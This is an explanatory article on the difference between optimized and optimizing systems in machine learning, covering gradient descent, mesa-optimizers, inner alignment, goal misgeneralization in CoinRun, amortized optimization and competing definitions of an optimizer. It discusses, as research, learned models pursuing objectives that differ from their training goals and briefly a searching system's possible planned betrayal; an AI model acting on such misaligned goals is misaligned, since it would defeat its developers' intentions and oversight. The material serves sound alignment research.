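# Optimized Systems and Optimizing Systems in Machine Learning

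## What is the difference between a system that was optimized and one that optimizes?

In machine learning, an optimized system is one chosen by an optimization process, which compares many possible versions by some score and keeps one that does well. An optimizing system, or optimizer, itself searches among options for those that score well on an objective. The neural networks behind today's AI products are all optimized systems, because developers train them with an optimization process such as gradient descent. Whether a particular network is also an optimizer depends on what it computes when it runs, and knowing how it was trained isn't enough to tell.

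### Weights, training and use

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, each of which sets the strength of a connection between two of the network's computing units. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) uses the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. A colour picture 100 pixels wide and 100 high consists of 30,000 numbers (a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel), and the network has to turn those numbers into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. Each layer of units combines the numbers it receives according to its weights and passes the result to the next layer, until the last layer produces the answer. One computation from input to output is called a forward pass.

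Instead of setting the weights by hand, developers choose an objective function, a rule that gives each option a score. They usually call it a loss or a cost if lower scores are better, and a reward if higher scores are better. For the cat and dog network, the options are settings of the weights, and the loss measures how far the network's answers are from the labels people attached to the pictures. Training is the search for weights that make the loss small, and *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) defines network training in much the same way.

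The usual method is gradient descent. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight: it tells the developer's software which way the loss would move, and how steeply, if that weight went up a little. Gradient descent shifts every weight a short way downhill, then measures the slopes again and repeats:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

Suppose a network has a single weight *w* and only multiplies its input by *w*. It is trained on one example, in which an input of 2 should give 6, with squared error as the loss, so the loss is (2*w* − 6)². At *w* = 1, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16, so a step size of 0.1 moves *w* to 2.6, where the loss is 0.64 and the slope is −3.2. The next step moves *w* to 2.92, and the loss drops to about 0.03. After a few more steps, *w* is practically 3 and the developer stops training. The finished program multiplies its input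 by 3. It doesn't contain the target of 6, the loss or the slopes, which were used only during training.

Run time, or inference, is when people use the trained model. A model's weights change during development and usually stay fixed after deployment, according to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), unless the model keeps learning in use. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, give the example of a user asking an AI system to plan a trip. The model draws on what it learned in training about geography and transport to produce an itinerary.

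Search means going through candidates, scoring them and keeping the best. Gradient descent searches among settings of the weights, moving from one setting to a slightly better one without listing them all. A chess program that tries out possible moves and the replies to them also searches, but it searches among moves and does so at run time.

### The 2019 statement

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the distinction its standard form in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They used "purpose" for what a system is optimized to do and "goal" for what the system itself optimizes for. Every AI system has a purpose in this sense, but one has to find out whether a given system has a goal.

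"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer mechanistically, as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, strategies or policies (a policy is a function from situations to actions) for those that score high on an objective function the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent meets this definition, and so does a planning algorithm that compares possible plans. Researchers dispute what should count as an optimizer, and Evan Hubinger, one of the paper's authors, told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define".

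The paper's best-known illustration is a bottle cap. The cap runs no algorithm, although one could describe it as maximizing the amount of water in the bottle, since it keeps water in much more reliably than an open neck would. The optimizer is the person who designed the cap, who looked through possible tools for one that would hold the water in.

Hubinger and colleagues also count image classifiers as optimized systems rather than optimizers. Gradient descent selects the weights for low classification error, and the trained network then turns pixels into a label without, in general, doing any optimization of its own. A neural network can in principle run a search, and they describe one that would predict the outcomes of several plans and pick the plan with the most desirable prediction. Their claim about classifiers is only that being good at classification does not make a network an optimizer.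 They hold that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, meaning the algorithm it runs, and that input-output behaviour does not settle the question.

### Two programs that give the same directions

For example, suppose a driver in town A wants to reach town C as cheaply as possible. The direct road costs 9. The road from A to town B costs 3 and the road from B to C costs 4, so going through B costs 7 and is the cheaper route.

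One engineer could do this sum once and write a program, the signpost, that stores only the instruction "from A, go to B." Another could write a program, the planner, that stores the three road costs. Each time a driver asks for a route, the planner adds 3 and 4, compares the total with 9 and returns the route with the lower total. Comparing two routes is about as small as a search can get, but the planner has all the parts that the 2019 definition requires: a set of options, an objective that the program represents (total cost) and a procedure that picks the best option by that objective.

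As long as prices hold, the programs are indistinguishable from outside. Both send the driver to B, and both are right.

Now suppose the cost of the road from B to C rises to 8. The route through B costs 3 + 8 = 11, and the direct road still costs 9. The signpost still directs drivers to B, a route that costs 2 more than the direct road. Once someone gives the planner the new cost, it compares 11 with 9 and returns the direct road. If nobody does, it still computes 7 for the route through B and sends drivers that way. A search finds the best option according to the system's information and objective, and either of these can be wrong.

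A program can adjust to new prices without being an optimizer. The first engineer could replace the signpost's instruction with a rule: if the road from B to C costs more than 6, go direct, and otherwise go to B. Since 3 + 6 = 9, this rule gives a cheapest route at every possible price of that one road. It never adds up a route, because the engineer did the comparison in advance and stored the result as a threshold. Changing a different price can expose the rule. If the road from A to B rises to 6 while the road from B to C stays at 4, the route through B costs 10, and the rule still gives that route even though the direct road costs 9. Well-chosen tests of behaviour are therefore evidence about what a program computes, sometimes strong evidence, but for any finite set of tests, some stored rule could pass them all.

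### Three questions that people run together

Much confusion about optimizers comes from failing to distinguish what process made a system, what the system computes when it runs, and what its behaviour causes.

| System | What made it | What it computes when it runs | What its behaviour brings about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | A designer's comparison of ways to hold water | Nothing | Water stays in the bottle |
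| Image classifier | Gradient descent on labelled pictures | A forward pass from pixels to label | Mostly correct labels, on pictures like those in training |
| Signpost | An engineer's comparison of two routes | Nothing beyond reading out a stored answer | The cheapest trip, while prices hold |
| Planner | A programmer's work | The cost of both routes, and which is lower | The cheapest trip, while its stored prices are right |

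On the 2019 definition only the column about computation decides whether something is an optimizer, and only the planner qualifies.

The fact that developers trained a classifier to have a low error doesn't show that the classifier itself minimizes error when it runs. For an ordinary classifier, the training loss compares the network's answer with a label. A new photograph submitted by a user has no label, so the network has no such loss to lower. The bottle cap example illustrates a different mistake, which is to see that some quantity ends up high and infer that a process inside the system is pushing it up.

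A system may also fail to bring about what its makers selected it for, because they selected it using only certain cases. An engineer chose the signpost's instruction because it was cheap, but after the price rise it is the expensive one. Machine-learning practitioners hold some data back from training because of a mild version of this problem. As Hanada explains, a network could memorize its training examples, answer all of them perfectly, and still fail on new ones, so developers measure its performance on a separate test set.

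### Mesa-optimizers and their objectives

If training happens to produce a network that runs a search, there are two optimizers to keep track of. One is the training optimizer, usually gradient descent, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base optimizer. The other is the network. They introduced names for the second case, and the literature has kept them:

- A **mesa-optimizer** is a trained model that is itself an optimizer.
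- A **mesa-objective** is the objective by which a mesa-optimizer chooses among its options.
- A **behavioural objective** is the objective that a system appears, from its behaviour, to be optimizing.

The prefix "mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimizer is one level above the training optimizer, and a mesa-optimizer is one level below it. The term refers to a whole trained network that implements an optimization process. *Risks from Learned Optimization* warns against reading it as a smaller agent that has formed inside the network. The planner in the route example is an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer, because a programmer wrote it. If gradient descent produced a network that computed a total for each route and picked the lowest, that network would be a mesa-optimizer, and its mesa-objective would be whatever quantity it actually totaled.

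A behavioural objective is a much looser concept. The paper ties it to inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer from behaviour a reward function that would explain it. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective, since one can always define a function that awards 1 for doing exactly what the system does and 0 for anything else. For a bottle cap, that objective is to behave like a bottle cap, which is true but uninformative. Behavioural objectives are also ambiguous. Before the price rise, "take the cheapest route" and "go to B" describe the signpost's behaviour equally well, and only the change in price distinguishes them.

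### Why AI safety researchers took up the distinction

Programmers write the training objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever objective training found that led to good scores on the training data. The two can therefore differ, and the difference may never show in the system's behavior as long as it only meets situations like those in training.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which an agent learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. In every training maze the doors are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, and training does not favor either goal. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to either. Hubinger and colleagues called the problem of closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the training objective inner alignment. They called the more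 familiar problem of choosing a training objective that matches what the programmers want outer alignment. They described their work at the time as speculative.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) reports the same pattern in real agents. In the main experiment, an agent plays CoinRun, a video game in which it avoids enemies and obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

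The researchers concluded that the agent had learned to move right, and further tests favoured this over the explanation that it was heading for the wall at the end. In the terms of the 2019 paper, this is a finding about the agent's behavioural objective. It doesn't show that the network compares possible moves by how far right they lead. A network that had only stored reactions to what is on the screen, tuned to levels with the coin on the right, could run past the coin in the same way.

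## Why does training by optimization not make a model an optimizer?

The CoinRun agent may have been comparing moves or replaying stored reactions, and nobody can tell which from its training scores. Training uses the loss to set the weights, but the finished model need not contain the loss, as with the one-weight network that ended up multiplying its input by 3. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training ends, the behaviour of an agent that learned from reward no longer depends on the training objective. The objective can affect later behaviour only through what the weights compute.

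### One problem, solved in advance and on the spot

Suppose the task is to take a number *x* and return the number *y* that minimizes (*y* − *x*)² + *y*². The first term is smallest at *y* = *x* and the second at *y* = 0. Their sum is smallest halfway between, at *y* = *x*/2, where its slope with respect to *y*, 4*y* − 2*x*, is zero. For *x* = 6, the best answer is 3, with a score of 9 + 9 = 18.

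An engineer trains a model with a single weight, *y* = *wx*, on the inputs 1 and 3. The slope of the average loss with respect to *w* is 20*w* − 10. Starting from *w* = 0 with a step size of 0.04, gradient descent moves *w* to 0.4, then 0.48, then 0.496, and on towards 0.5, where the engineer freezes it. Given 6, an input not used in training, the model returns 3 after one multiplication.

Another engineer writes a program that searches, with no training. For *x* = 6, it starts at *y* = 0, calculates the slope, 4*y* − 12, and moves *y* downhill by a tenth of the slope. Repeating this moves *y* to 1.2, 1.92, 2.352 and so on towards 3. Each step closes 40% of the remaining distance, so after ten steps *y* is about 2.98.

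Both engineers ran gradient descent on the same objective, but the first adjusted the weight *w* before anyone asked about 6, while the second adjusted the answer *y* after the question arrived. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) notes a limiting case in which the two procedures are identical. If there is only one input, and the model is just a number that it returns, then training the model is the same as solving the problem. With many inputs the procedures differ, because training changes a weight that all the answers share instead of changing a single answer.

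If the second term of the objective changes to 3*y*², the best answer for *x* = 6 drops to 1.5. Given the new formula, the searching program produces 1.2, 1.44, 1.488 and continues toward 1.5. The trained model still multiplies by 0.5 and returns 3, which scores 36 on the new objective, compared with 27 for the best answer. The engineer has to retrain the model to get 1.5.

### What a low loss leaves open

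A program could also get every training input right by storing two answers, 0.5 for the input 1 and 1.5 for the input 3. The table compares this program with the others, with the search run long enough that rounding doesn't matter.

| Program | Inputs 1 and 3 | Input 6 | Input 6, with 3*y*² in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stored answers | 0.5 and 1.5 | No answer | No answer |
| Multiply by 0.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
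| Search, with the old objective built in | 0.5 and 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Search, with the objective supplied alongside the input | 0.5 and 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

All four have an average training score of 2.5, the lowest possible, so an engineer can't use the training score to tell them apart. Testing on a new input identifies the program that stores its answers. Changing the objective distinguishes the last program from the others, but it doesn't distinguish the search with a built-in objective from the plain multiplication. A mesa-optimizer would normally be a search with a built-in objective, because training would have put its objective into the weights, and a later change in what the developers want would not alter it.

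Adapting to a new objective also does not prove that a model searches, just as adjusting to a new road price did not. If the second term is *cy*², a network that received *c* as an input during training could learn the formula *x*/(1 + *c*) and return 1.5 for *x* = 6 and *c* = 3 without searching.

Selection still supports predictions about behaviour under familiar conditions. Without looking inside the model, we can expect it to return something close to *x*/2 on inputs like those in training, because training kept the weight that scored well. Hubinger and colleagues grant that any learned algorithm's output will do well on the training objective to the degree that training selected the algorithm on that objective. Such predictions hold equally well for the rule and the search, so they are not evidence for one over the other.

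### Amortized and direct optimization

The two engineers' approaches are called direct and amortized optimization. Direct optimization searches for the best answer each time a problem comes up. Amortized optimization does the heavy computation during training, then uses a fixed learned function to produce each answer. It is called amortized because the computation used in training is spread over every later use. The term comes from statistics, and Beren Millidge's post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* applied the distinction to arguments about AI safety. According to the post, almost all contemporary machine learning is amortized, including essentially all supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers.

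Amos gives an example of how much time a trained component can save. In a network that compresses and rebuilds pictures of handwritten digits, each picture poses its own small optimization problem. Solving 1,024 of these problems from scratch took 8 seconds, while the trained component reached solutions of the same quality in 0.4 milliseconds. If training the component took an hour, the time saved would equal the training time after about 450 such batches.

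Training can also leave out the problem's objective. In the quadratic problem, the first engineer could have computed the best answers beforehand and trained the model to match them by minimizing the squared distance between its output and *x*/2. The training software would then never compute (*y* − *x*)² + *y*². Amos calls this regression-based learning, as opposed to objective-based learning, and warns that it can fail when a problem has several best answers. For example, 1 and −1 both minimize the objective (*y*² − 1)². A model trained on both answers by squared error learns to output their average, 0, which is a worse answer than any other value between them. A search that started near either answer would not end at 0.

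Amos defines a fully amortized model as one that maps the problem to an answer without access to the objective. He says such models typically can't match the accuracy of standard solvers, and that they struggle when the range of problems is too wide or when the best answer jumps unpredictably from one problem to the next. They also don't make intractable problems tractable. In most successful cases, a conventional method could already solve a single instance reasonably well, and the difficulty was having to solve a great many.

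According to beren, a direct optimizer with unlimited computing power would find the best solution to the problem, while an amortized one would become a perfect model of the solutions in its training data, even if those solutions were mediocre. A reader replied that in practice a developer with more computing power would use some of it to generate more and better data. This seems right for systems that learn from their own experience, so the contrast holds best when the data are fixed.

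### Why real systems mix the two

A designer can combine the two. Amos calls a model semi-amortized if it has access to the objective at run time and usually improves its answer in steps. A common version learns a good starting point and then takes a few gradient steps from it.

The quadratic problem shows how much a learned starting point can shorten a search. Suppose the second term changes only a little, from *y*² to 1.5*y*². The best answer for *x* = 6 is then 2.4, and a step size of 0.1 halves the remaining distance each time. A search from 0 starts 2.4 away and takes two steps to get within 0.6, which is where a search from the old model's answer, 3, starts. The old answer therefore saves two steps. With the larger change to 3*y*², the best answer is 1.5, midway between 0 and 3, so the old answer saves no steps.

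Game-playing systems combine learned functions with search. In AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, learned functions suggest promising moves and estimate how good a position is, and a search uses them to explore lines of play. beren describes this combination as usual wherever developers use direct optimization at all, because the learned suggestions make the search far more efficient.

Chatbot developers face the same choice. A comment under the post compares two uses of a reward model, a network trained to score answers. A developer can have the chatbot write many answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, which requires no extra training but much more computation each time the chatbot is used. Alternatively, the developer can train the chatbot on the scores until a single answer tends to score well.

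The mixture is useful in practice when conditions change. Anyone who has the objective can check an amortized answer, even though the model can't. In the example with 3*y*², the slope is 12 at the model's answer of 3, but it would be 0 at a best answer. Amos suggests using such checks to decide when to hand a problem to a slower optimizer.

### When might training favour a model that searches?

The argument so far shows that a model can score well without searching, but it doesn't rule out that a model trained by gradient descent learns to search. We can't infer that a model minimizes a loss because it was trained on that loss, or that it does no search because it was trained only to predict. A fully amortized model is a black box in Amos's scheme. Its designer gave it no objective, but the definition allows it to have learned one. In beren's terms, the question about mesa-optimizers is whether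 amortized optimization will produce a direct optimizer somewhere inside the learned function.

Hubinger and colleagues thought it might under some conditions, and offered theoretical reasons rather than experiments. They begin with the variety of the task. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training has no need of anything else. But suppose that a model will meet *N* situations, each of which calls for a completely different policy. Effort spent on tuning the weights has to be divided among all *N*, whereas a search at run time can spend all its effort on the situation at hand. They measure effort in bits, where one bit cuts the set of remaining candidates in half. If training has *P* bits to spend, and it costs *f*(*s*) of them to produce a model capable of *s* bits of search, then the effort that reaches each situation is

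(*P* − *f*(*s*)) / *N* + *s*

Suppose, for illustration, that *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*s*) is *s*². With two situations, the best value of *s* is 1, so search supplies one of the roughly 500 bits each situation gets, and tuning supplies the rest. With 60 situations, the best value of *s* is 30, and search supplies 30 of about 32 bits. Without search, each of the 60 situations would get only about 17 bits.

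Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and admit that *N* is somewhat vague. This vagueness matters in the quadratic problem, which has infinitely many inputs but an *N* of 1 in the formula, because one multiplication works for all of them. Search is favoured more when the good answers have less in common, so training data can be enormous and varied on the surface without favouring search.

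Their next reason is compression. Training tends to favour simpler solutions, and a search procedure can be much shorter than a list of everything it would find. They imagine a model that has to output a path through one long, complicated maze. A general method for finding a path through any maze takes much less description than a list of every turn in this one. A training process that strongly favoured short descriptions might therefore find a maze-solver even if it had used only one maze. The effect disappears when there is no structure to exploit, as with a classifier trained on random noise.

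The rest of their conditions concern the model and the training process:

- **Range of algorithms.** A model that learns the output for each input separately, like the two stored answers above, can never be a mesa-optimizer. Larger and more flexible models can represent more procedures, searches among them.
- **Reachability.** Gradient descent improves a model by small steps, so it can only find a search if there is a path to it along which performance mostly improves. Half a search may be no better than none.
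- **Memory.** A model that can save intermediate results and return to them has more time to finish a search.
- **Limits on compute.** Penalizing slow models favours doing the work in advance, during training.
- **Built-in optimization.** If the designers have already supplied a search, as in AlphaGo, the model gains less from learning its own.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also suggests that training a model to predict people might make learned search more likely, since people often plan, and a model that can reason about planning might reuse the same machinery to plan. This is the most speculative factor on the paper's list, but it applies to any model trained on human writing. To make learned search less likely, the paper proposes keeping each system's task narrow and building many specialized systems instead of one general one.

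### The case against

Critics have concentrated on the compression argument. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that it is much weaker when every candidate program has the same fixed amount of computation and training doesn't push hard for short descriptions, which is the usual situation in deep learning. A developer fixes the size of the network beforehand, and each forward pass uses about the same amount of computation whatever the network does. A search uses part of that computation on options it will discard, when the network could have used it on a better rule. The post concludes that search is less likely than people commonly believe, though it concedes that nobody really knows which programs gradient descent favours in realistic settings.

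The quadratic problem is an extreme case. Each step of the second engineer's search replaces *y* with 0.6*y* + 0.2*x*, so ten steps starting from *y* = 0 give the same result as multiplying *x* by about 0.497. When computation is limited, training should therefore favor the single multiplication over the ten steps. Few interesting problems can be simplified this much. Nobody knows a short formula for the best move in chess, for example, and there a search and the best rule that fits the computation limit are much more closely matched.

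*Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]* disputes a comparison between AI training and natural selection by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. The post argues that search isn't a compact solution for a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. A search program can be short because the programmer writes one step and tells the computer to repeat it. A transformer uses each weight only once on the way from input to output, so ten rounds of search would need ten copies of the step in successive layers, and gradient descent would have to learn each copy separately. If this is right, the compression argument is much weaker for transformers.

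The same post argues that gradient descent improves each weight as if the others were fixed, so it would be a great coincidence for the weights to form a coordinated loop. This argument seems weaker. The slopes are computed that way, but each update changes all the weights at once, and parts that are useful in combination can develop together over a long training run. The author published the post unfinished because of a paper that seemed to refute it, but later decided that the paper, which found a variant of gradient descent inside simplified one-layer transformers trained on very particular problems, did not show that such loops are easy to learn.

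beren is also inclined to doubt that today's networks contain powerful searches, since a forward pass has a fixed length and makes no provision for branching. One commenter thought that this claimed too much, because the space of possible networks is very large and nobody knows what structure a direct optimizer needs. beren himself marks out an exception. A language model reads the text it has already produced, so a search could be spread over many forward passes, with the text as its memory. The argument about loops has little to say against that, because the model uses the same weights again on every pass.

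Arguments of this kind can make learned search seem more or less likely, but they can't establish whether a particular network does it. Hubinger and colleagues left experiments out of their 2019 paper because they expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. They added that even a candidate system would be hard to judge, because neural networks are hard to interpret and there was no general, precise definition of "optimizer."

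## What counts as an optimizer, and do the definitions agree?

Researchers still have no agreed definition of "optimizer". *Defining optimization*, a page by a research group that works on the problem, says that people feel they know optimization when they see it but struggle to define it exactly. The 2019 definition requires an internal search guided by an explicitly represented objective, so whether a system counts as an optimizer depends on what it computes. Under most rival definitions, it depends on what the system brings about, or on how well one can predict the system by treating it as if it had a goal. The definitions all count a chess program that tries out moves before playing one as an optimizer, but they give different answers for a thermostat.

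### Scoring the result

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed ignoring the mechanism and measuring how small a target a process hits. This takes a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and some way of counting the outcomes. Then

optimization power = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

The score is in bits, and each extra bit means that half as many outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose there are 64 routes between two towns, and a program returns the second cheapest. Two routes, including that one, are at least as good, so the program scores log₂(64 ÷ 2) = 5 bits. The cheapest route would score 6.

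A program that stored this route years ago gets the same score as one that has just compared all 64. The score also depends on which routes are counted. If someone adds 64 absurd detours to the map, the score for the same answer rises from 5 bits to 6, although the program has done nothing new. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, therefore adds a default distribution of the outcomes expected if the system did nothing or took some standard action. If drivers left to themselves already choose one of the two cheapest routes half the time, the program's answer scores only 1 bit.

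Yudkowsky would call something an optimization process only if doing so shortens the description of what one observes and no better description leaves it out. A high score is not enough. A coin that lands heads thirty times in a row scores 30 bits, because it has hit one sequence in about a billion. But if the coin always lands heads, that fact explains the whole sequence, and supposing that the coin wants heads adds nothing. He accepted that whether something counts as an optimizer then depends on the observer. A mind powerful enough to model human brains as machinery might not need to think of people as having aims.

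A reader of the post objected that a high score can be evidence against an optimizer. If any optimizer in the area would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result suggests that there was none, even though chance alone would produce such a result only once in 1,024 tries.

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, criticized the simpler, related idea that a system optimizes for a quantity if the quantity is higher than it would be without the system, or with the system's parts randomly scrambled. The bottle cap passes this test, and so does the human liver. A person couldn't earn money without a liver, so the test implies that the liver optimizes for the person's bank balance, which is absurd.

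Filan later found cases where the removal test makes the opposite error. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he imagines playing Go, thinking through possible moves and choosing those likely to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or vanishes. Removing Filan would make his side more likely to win, so by the removal test he isn't optimizing for a win. The test can miss someone who is plainly searching for a good move, and it also counts things as optimizers that are only well made or necessary.

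### Steering without searching

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, thought the 2019 definition left out too much. His post *Selection vs Control* (2019) divides optimization into two clusters. A selection process can try any of its options, gets a score for each one it tries, and is judged only on its final choice. A control process, such as the targeting system of a heat-seeking missile, takes a single path through the world, where every decision counts and changes what it can do next.

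Demski's missile may have a simple model of its target's position and an objective represented within that model. But if it calculates its steering from a formula instead of comparing possible courses, it has no "goal" in the 2019 sense. (Demski wasn't sure how actual missiles work.) Plants, which he likens to very complex thermostats, also fall outside the 2019 definition, although they achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings.

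A chess program falls into both clusters. It is a controller because every move in a real game counts, but it selects each move by trying out many in a model of the game. Demski holds that one should judge the selection by the options in the model and the control by what happens in the world. By that standard, the route planner with an outdated road price is a perfect selector, since it picks the cheapest route by its own figures, but a poor controller, since it sends drivers the expensive way.

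He tried several ways of making the distinction exact. The best was that selection is offline, meaning that only the end result matters, while control is online, meaning that each outcome matters as it happens. But natural selection, which he considers an obvious selection process, looks more like an online one. He ended by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system, and said he was still somewhat confused about it.

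Demski's distinction matters for safety because a controller could push the world hard in a bad direction without comparing any options. He thought such a system might be severely misaligned but would not carry out an explicitly planned betrayal, which is more of a worry with systems that search. He also warned that nobody understood learned optimizers well enough to be confident about this.

### Recovering from a disturbance

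In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint starts from a short program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. It begins with an estimate of 1 and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce an objective that is lowest at the right answer. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the next step begins to correct it, and the program still ends at 1.414. Most programs would crash or return a wrong answer if someone overwrote a central variable mid-run.

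Flint generalizes this to physical systems. He defines an optimizing system as one that can start anywhere in a broad set of configurations, the basin of attraction, and moves towards a much smaller set of target configurations even when something disturbs it. This is far wider than the 2019 definition. A ball in a valley qualifies, because it rolls to the bottom even if someone nudges it. A tree does too, since it can grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down. A satellite doesn't, because a push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back.

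The bottle cap fails Flint's definition for a similar reason. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the starting set, and a molecule that got out would have no tendency to return. Flint also excludes a network that identifies faces in a single forward pass.

Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. A robot in the valley that moves the ball to the bottom can lift it over a barrier that would have stopped it rolling, so the system withstands more kinds of disturbance. The system is also fragile in new ways, because a tiny change to the robot's code could disable the robot or make it send the ball to the top.

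The planner from the route example is an optimizer under the 2019 definition but does badly on Flint's test. Suppose someone changes its stored total for the route through B from 7 to 10 just after the planner computes it. The planner compares 10 with 9, returns the direct road and stops. A search that scores each option only once cannot recover from an error in a score. The ball does recover from a disturbance, even though it doesn't compare options.

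### Treating a system as if it had a goal

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can use physics, or assume that it will work as designed, as most people do with an alarm clock. One can also treat it as a rational agent, ask what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett called this last strategy the intentional stance, and argued that if it predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in great detail, the system really does have beliefs. He applied the strategy to people, clams and chess computers, and "more modestly" to thermostats.

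Dennett comes close to Flint in a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*. He describes patterns in human affairs that persist despite physical disturbances and that people explain by beliefs and desires.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett wanted a stricter test. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he points out that an animal looks for food in many ways, set off by different things it senses, and that no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food is useful because it unifies them. There is much less reason to talk this way about a simple thermostat, because one temperature-sensitive switch explains everything it does.

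Critics of the 2019 work used Dennett's intentional stance to question whether internal search matters so much. A tree behaves as if it were maximizing the sunlight on its leaves, and that description predicts its behavior well whether or not it searches. An agent that does search can still be hard to predict from its objective if it plans with a bad model of a new environment. Defenders of the internal view replied that knowing the mechanism at least helps people see where predictions are likely to fail, such as where the agent's evaluations stop matching its surroundings. Hubinger and colleagues conceded part of the critics' point. They assumed that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but said it was unclear whether search was necessary or sufficient for one.

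*Grokking the Intentional Stance* proposes that people in AI safety stop arguing about whether future systems will "be agents" and instead discuss how much sense it makes, given the available information, to treat a particular system as one. This seems sensible for prediction, but it is less help to an engineer who has to judge before deployment what a network will do in untested situations.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that an experimenter could in principle run. Roughly, a system counts as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Suppose someone rewires a thermostat so that its switch turns on a cooler instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the cooler and makes the room colder. A person at the switch would notice and turn the cooler off, so the person passes the test and the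 thermostat fails it.

Kenton and colleagues turned their definition into an algorithm for finding agents in data. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticizes the algorithm for needing a causal diagram with extra variables for the rules governing the ordinary ones. In one example, the algorithm finds an agent when these variables are included but not when they are left out of essentially the same model. The paper also objects that the algorithm assumes some variables represent the agent's utility, and that it gives a yes-or-no answer where a measure of degree would suit the subject better.

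### Six systems, seven verdicts

The table applies each definition to six systems. A game policy network takes a position in a game such as Go and returns a probability for each move. The program then plays the most likely move. With tree search, the program also plays out moves and replies in a model of the game before choosing. All the weights are frozen, and "gradient descent" refers to the training procedure itself.

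| Definition | Bottle cap | Thermostat | Image classifier | Policy network alone | Same network with tree search | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search, explicit objective | No | No | No, in general | Unknown without looking inside | Yes | Yes |
| High optimization power and no simpler account | No | No | Doubtful | Yes, for most observers | Yes, for most observers | Yes, for most observers |
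| Result better than if removed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Selection or control | Neither | Control | Neither | Control | Control, with selection inside | Selection |
| Converges despite disturbance | No | Yes, together with the room | No | Yes, against opponents it usually beats | Yes, against more opponents | Yes |
| Intentional stance | No gain | Small gain | Little gain | Yes | Yes | Little gain |
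| Adapts if its actions have other effects | No | No | No | No | Yes, once it has the new rules | Yes |

Hubinger and colleagues gave the first row's verdicts on the bottle cap, the classifier and learning algorithms. Demski classed the thermostat as a controller and neural network training as selection. Flint judged the bottle cap, a face-recognizing network and gradient descent on an objective with a single lowest point. Most of the other entries come from applying a definition's wording to a case its author didn't discuss, so they are open to argument.

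The removal test gives the same answer in every column, so it doesn't distinguish the systems. Under every other test, the cap fails and the program with tree search passes. The definitions disagree about the thermostat, which corrects errors without comparing options. It passes if correcting errors is enough and fails if an optimizer has to choose between options.

The definitions also disagree about the policy network, but for a different reason. It may beat strong players, and assuming that it is trying to win may be the best available way to predict its next fifty moves. But if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would play as before and lose, so it fails the causal test. If programmers entered the new rule into the tree search, the program would start finding moves that give territory away, although the old network's suggestions would still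 direct some of the search to the wrong moves. The network's strong play doesn't settle whether it meets the 2019 definition, just as the CoinRun agent's scores didn't.

### When is an objective explicitly represented?

A thermostat usually stores its target temperature as a number, so it represents its target explicitly. It fails the 2019 definition only because it doesn't search. Demski adds that a thermostat-like device could have many sensors and responses, with no single part storing the target.

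In trained models, it is unclear what it means for an objective to be "represented." The model that learned to multiply by 0.5 was solving the problem of minimizing (*y* − *x*)² + *cy*² with *c* = 1. The best weight for any *c* is 1/(1 + *c*), so anyone who knows the form of the problem can work out from the weight 0.5 that *c* is 1. Changing the weight to 0.25 gives the best answers for *c* = 3. If an objective counts as represented whenever an outsider can recover it from the weights, then this model represents one, even though all it does is multiply by 0.5.

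On a stricter reading, an optimizer must compute a score for each option and choose by those scores. The planner does this, since it computes totals of 7 and 9 as it runs, and changing one of them changes the route it returns. Researchers could test a network for this by finding internal values that seem to be scores, altering them and checking whether the choice changes as predicted. Success would be good evidence that the network computes and uses scores, but failure would be weak evidence against it, because the scores might be spread over thousands of units in a form nobody recognizes. It is also not obvious that humans meet the stricter reading, though Hubinger and colleagues class human brains as mesa-optimizers.

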